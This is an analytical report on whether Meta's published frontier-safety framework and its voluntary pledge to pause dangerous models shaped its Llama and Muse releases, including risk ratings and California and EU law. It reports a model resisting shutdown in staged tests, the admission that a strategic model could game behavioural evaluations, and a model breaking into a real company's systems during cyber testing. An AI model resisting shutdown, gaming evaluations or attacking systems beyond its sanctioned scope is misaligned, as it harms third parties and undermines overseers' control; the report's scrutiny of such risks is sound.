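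Meta's score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* rose from 1.10 in the winter edition (2025), when it received a D and came sixth, to 1.32 in the summer edition, on a scale where an A is worth 4. In the summer edition, the institute credited Meta with a framework that gave more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats. It also counted Meta's provisions on loss of control among the industry's constructive attempts at existential safety, though the panel judged these attempts "entirely inadequate".

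The same edition lists Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that "have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" as they approach their own limits. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the board. "Weakened" is the fairer word for Meta, because its 2026 text still has a conditional duty to stop.

The institute advised Meta to make its thresholds measurable and to set up a way to audit the framework. An auditor with access to unreleased models could check whether Meta had stopped work on a dangerous one, which the experts could not do from published documents and the company's own survey answers.

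## Whether the promise has governed Meta's releases

Outsiders cannot see Meta's training runs, so they have to judge whether it kept the promise from the models it released and what it published with them. No release from July 2024 to October 2026 clearly breaks the promise, but the promise may never have applied to some of the models.

### Which models the rule covers

In the introduction to its 2025 framework, Meta used the Seoul text's wording and applied the rules to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. In the appendix, it defined frontier AI more narrowly, as models that "exceed" those capabilities.

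Llama was Meta's family of open models until 2025. Read strictly, neither the introduction nor the appendix would cover a Llama model that trailed the leaders by a few months, so Meta could publish it without any risk rating and still comply with both its framework and Commitment IV. If the model matched the leaders, only the introduction would cover it. Both would apply only if it surpassed every rival.

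"Match or exceed" is the better reading, because Meta wrote the framework to meet the Seoul commitments. The difference matters little at the critical level, since a model that only equals its rivals could hardly enable an attack that was impossible with any of them. It matters more at the high level, where the framework forbids release.

An open-weight model's rank is a poor guide to its danger. A downloadable model that is six months behind the leading closed models may be more useful to an attacker, because the closed models come with filters and account bans.

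According to the model card that Unsloth reproduced, Meta did not count Muse Glimmer as frontier AI in August 2026 because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark, Meta's best model. By that logic, an older model falls outside Meta's framework whenever Meta builds a better one. Meta rated Muse Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence".

### The releases in order

| Release | Weights | Risk level Meta published | Meta's stated reason |
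|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Published | None, as Meta had no framework yet | Openness prevents a few companies from holding all the power |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Published | None in the model card | Openness is good for developers, Meta and the world |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Withheld | "High" before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after | None at launch; Wang cited elevated risks in June |
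| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Published | "Moderate or lower" | Wide access, and little new risk |
| Muse Wonder, 12 October 2026 | No announcement at launch | Unconfirmed, though Meta published a model card | None at launch |
| Muse Spark Open, 15 October 2026 | Published | None in the announcement, only that it met the thresholds | Everyone should have access to the best models |

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B two months after the Seoul summit and described two uplift studies in its technical paper. In one, 62 volunteers from Meta attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet and then a similar one with the model as well. Neither beginners nor experts did significantly better with the model. In the other, pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, and those with the model did not do significantly better than those without it. Both studies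 used access to the internet alone as the baseline, which is stricter than the baseline Meta adopted in 2025.

Meta's first big release after the framework was Llama 4, published in April 2025 as two models, Scout and Maverick. Meta wrote in the model card that they did not introduce a risk that could plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. It also described tests for chemical and biological weapons, but gave no results and did not use the framework's risk levels. The framework did not require Meta to publish a level, and may not have applied to Llama 4 at all, because Google had released a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, less than two weeks earlier. Meta left that model out of its comparisons.

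A third Llama 4 model, Behemoth, was more plausibly frontier AI. Meta said that Behemoth, while still in training, beat leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on several science and mathematics tests. Meta had planned to release it that spring but did not. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a launch, which is a concern about performance rather than safety.

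### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

With Muse Spark, Meta used its levels in public for the first time. In its safety report, Meta rated the model in three areas:

| Area | Before safeguards | As released in Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Likely "high" | "Moderate or lower" |
| Cybersecurity | "Moderate or lower" | "Moderate or lower" |
| Loss of control | "Moderate or lower" | "Moderate or lower" |

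Meta gave the high rating because it could not rule out that a public release without safeguards would materially contribute to an attack. Muse Spark scored roughly 50% on a test of practical virology, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) mentions that Meta had already filtered the training data, so filtering alone was evidently not enough to rule out the risk.

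The cyber rating rested mainly on Muse Spark's weak performance. The model solved 65% of a standard set of hacking puzzles at the first attempt, against 93% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and completed none of ten longer attack scenarios. In *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the outside security company Irregular similarly found that the model solved four of six hard tasks at least once but could not complete a whole attack.

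Meta also relied on Muse Spark's limited capabilities when it rated the model's loss-of-control risk moderate or lower. In staged tests of whether a model acts against its operators, such as by resisting shutdown, Muse Spark scored 48%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta judged that the model was not capable enough to turn such tendencies into one of the framework's scenarios. This argument is reasonable for one model, but it weakens with each more capable successor. Meta also conceded that a sufficiently strategic model could adjust its answers to make the tests look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

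Meta found a high risk in Muse Spark, added safeguards, tested them and only then released the model, which is the best evidence that the framework affects what Meta does. But it cleared the model only for use within Meta AI, and some of its reasoning would not apply to an open release. In one test of multi-step tasks, Muse Spark complied with 26% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta treated most such results as a baseline for the future because attackers could not yet connect their own tools to the model, but anyone who downloaded its weights could do so immediately.

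Meta did less testing on Muse Glimmer, which it distilled from Muse Spark (trained to imitate the larger model). It tested Muse Glimmer for chemical and biological risks but inferred the other two ratings from those of Muse Spark. The inference is fair, since the smaller model is weaker and Muse Spark's ratings were based mostly on its limited abilities. But the model card has no results for copies retrained to do harm. Meta promises such tests in its 2026 framework for downloadable frontier models, and Muse Glimmer did not count as one.

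### The test that reached a real company

Meta's assessment of cybersecurity risk changed within months. The company released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, it could no longer rule out high cybersecurity risk before safeguards, though it again rated the risk with safeguards as moderate or lower.

On 5 August Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during cyber tests and broken into the systems of a real outside organisation. CNN covered the incident that month in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg, describing the attack as autonomous and questioning Meta's containment, its monitoring and how it authorised weaker guardrails for the tests.

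The incident does not prove that the model crossed the critical threshold, because the relevant scenario in the 2025 framework requires a fully updated target with excellent defences, and Meta did not name the victim. The incident also does not contradict the July report, since Meta had already said that the risk might be high before safeguards.

In April, Muse Spark could not finish a simulated attack, but by early August its successor had compromised a real target. This weakens the idea that Meta's cyber thresholds describe a distant danger. Critics have complained that a lot of serious crime falls below the point at which Meta would stop, and this attack is an example.

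The harm also came during testing, before any decision about the next release. Most of Meta's rules for the high risk level restrict deployment, so they would not have prevented it. Meta's 2026 test for continued development is better suited to this kind of failure, but it applies only to catastrophes, and one break-in is far from catastrophic.

Testers often weaken a model's refusals on purpose, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do. This condition is artificial for a hosted model, but an attacker can create roughly the same one with an open model on their own hardware. The incident is therefore more relevant to Meta's open releases than to its chatbot.

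### Safety or business

No public evidence shows that the rule has stopped Meta from developing or releasing a model. Meta has not announced that it rated a model critical or halted one, though a halt might not become public. The decision to withhold Muse Spark's weights is the strongest candidate for a case where the rule applied.

In June, Wang said Meta had kept the model closed because early training had revealed elevated risks. That explanation fits the safety report, because many of the safeguards worked only on a hosted model. But Meta did not give this reason when it launched the model in April, and its report did not attribute the closed release to a failed test for an open one.

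Business reasons would explain the decision just as well. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta had spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and rebuilt its AI division, and it connects Muse Spark's strengths to Meta's product ambitions. A company that publishes its best model helps its rivals and gives up some of the revenue it could earn by selling access. Meta later sold access to its models, offering Muse Wonder to developers and as part of a paid agent (Constantin, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, 2026), and had not decided whether to publish the weights.

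Muse Spark Open is a better test of the promise, because Meta published a large model from the family it had kept closed six months earlier. In September, Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and was undecided about version 1.3, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Muse Spark Open appears to be version 1.2. It has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and runs on two powerful desktop computers.

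Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It added that it had given the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Seven weeks later, in early December, there was no public sign of the report, although search engines may not have indexed it yet.

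Muse Spark was probably high-risk without its safeguards, and version 1.1 raised the same concern about hacking. For a more capable successor to pass as an open release, Meta must have found safeguards that still work on other people's computers, revised its estimate of the underlying risk, or changed its standard between April and October.

Extra safety training alone would be weak evidence, because people can easily remove refusals by retraining the model. A lower estimate of the risk could be legitimate if better tests showed that the earlier models were less dangerous than Meta feared. The estimate could also be lower if Meta compared its model with competing ones, which would make the added risk look small. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin, but wrote that it was competing with Chinese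 models released months before. Meta assessed the model under the later Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the thresholds may also have differed.

Releasing the model because safeguards or tests had improved would be consistent with Commitment IV, but releasing it because the baseline had risen or the threshold had been relaxed would not. The full evaluation report could settle much of this question by showing how the model performed after hostile retraining. Until Meta publishes that evidence, the release slightly supports the critics' case, because Meta asked people to trust a decision that it cannot reverse.

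Business reasons again explain the release more simply. Meta published the weights three days after it launched Muse Wonder, when Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer its best product. Lambert also noted that Meta published its weights before two other Western developers, Reflection and Mistral, could publish those of their own new models. A company with no safety rule might also have withheld its newest model's weights and published those of older and smaller models. The newest model is usually also the riskiest, so the pattern of releases does not show whether Meta was motivated by safety or business.

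### What the law adds

The Seoul pledge has no penalty, and Meta can rewrite the framework that sets its terms. But since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has made parts of such frameworks enforceable. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. It must explain in the framework how it sets and assesses thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from using models internally. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

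SB 53 requires a company to follow its own written rules, but lets it decide where to set its thresholds and whether to include a stopping rule. If Meta continued to develop a critical model without the safeguards its framework requires, it could face a penalty in California. If it first loosened the framework, it could continue lawfully, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance.

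Meta's change log gives no reason for the new label that Meta put on the critical level in April 2026. If SB 53 applied to Meta by then and the change was material, Meta had to publish a justification, in the log or elsewhere.

Whether the law applies depends on computing power. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million, which Meta easily exceeds, and has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A common estimate for training is six calculations per active weight per token. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active weights, would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach the line:

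6 × 42 billion × 400 trillion ≈ 10²⁶

That is about ten times the 40 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. Later rounds of training also count and could add a lot, but Muse Spark Open may well fall below the line. Muse Wonder or a model still in training could bring Meta under California's law, but the duty to follow the framework would cover only Meta's models above the line. That duty could therefore apply to Meta's hosted flagship but not to its largest open release.

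The August incident might not have triggered a report either. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These include loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that physically harmed no one would not obviously qualify.

The European Union's threshold is lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the same estimate, Muse Spark Open would reach that threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens. Developers of such models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

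Open weights do not remove those duties. The act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation, but Constantin points out that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so publishing Muse Wonder's weights would probably change little for Meta under this part of the law. Muse Glimmer is a better candidate for the exemption because it is small and has a standard open-source licence. Muse Spark Open might not qualify even without systemic risk, because its licence has commercial restrictions.

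In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these rules. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta must still obey the act and find its own way to show that it does.

Under the safety chapter of the code Meta refused to sign, a company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This is close to Commitment IV of the Seoul pledge, but under the code a regulator can check the company's judgement. Meta objected to the code as a whole, not specifically to this rule. It could have signed the safety chapter alone, as Elon Musk's company xAI did.

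Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, fine developers and order a model off the market. An order against an open model could stop Meta from distributing the weights in Europe but would not remove copies people had already downloaded.
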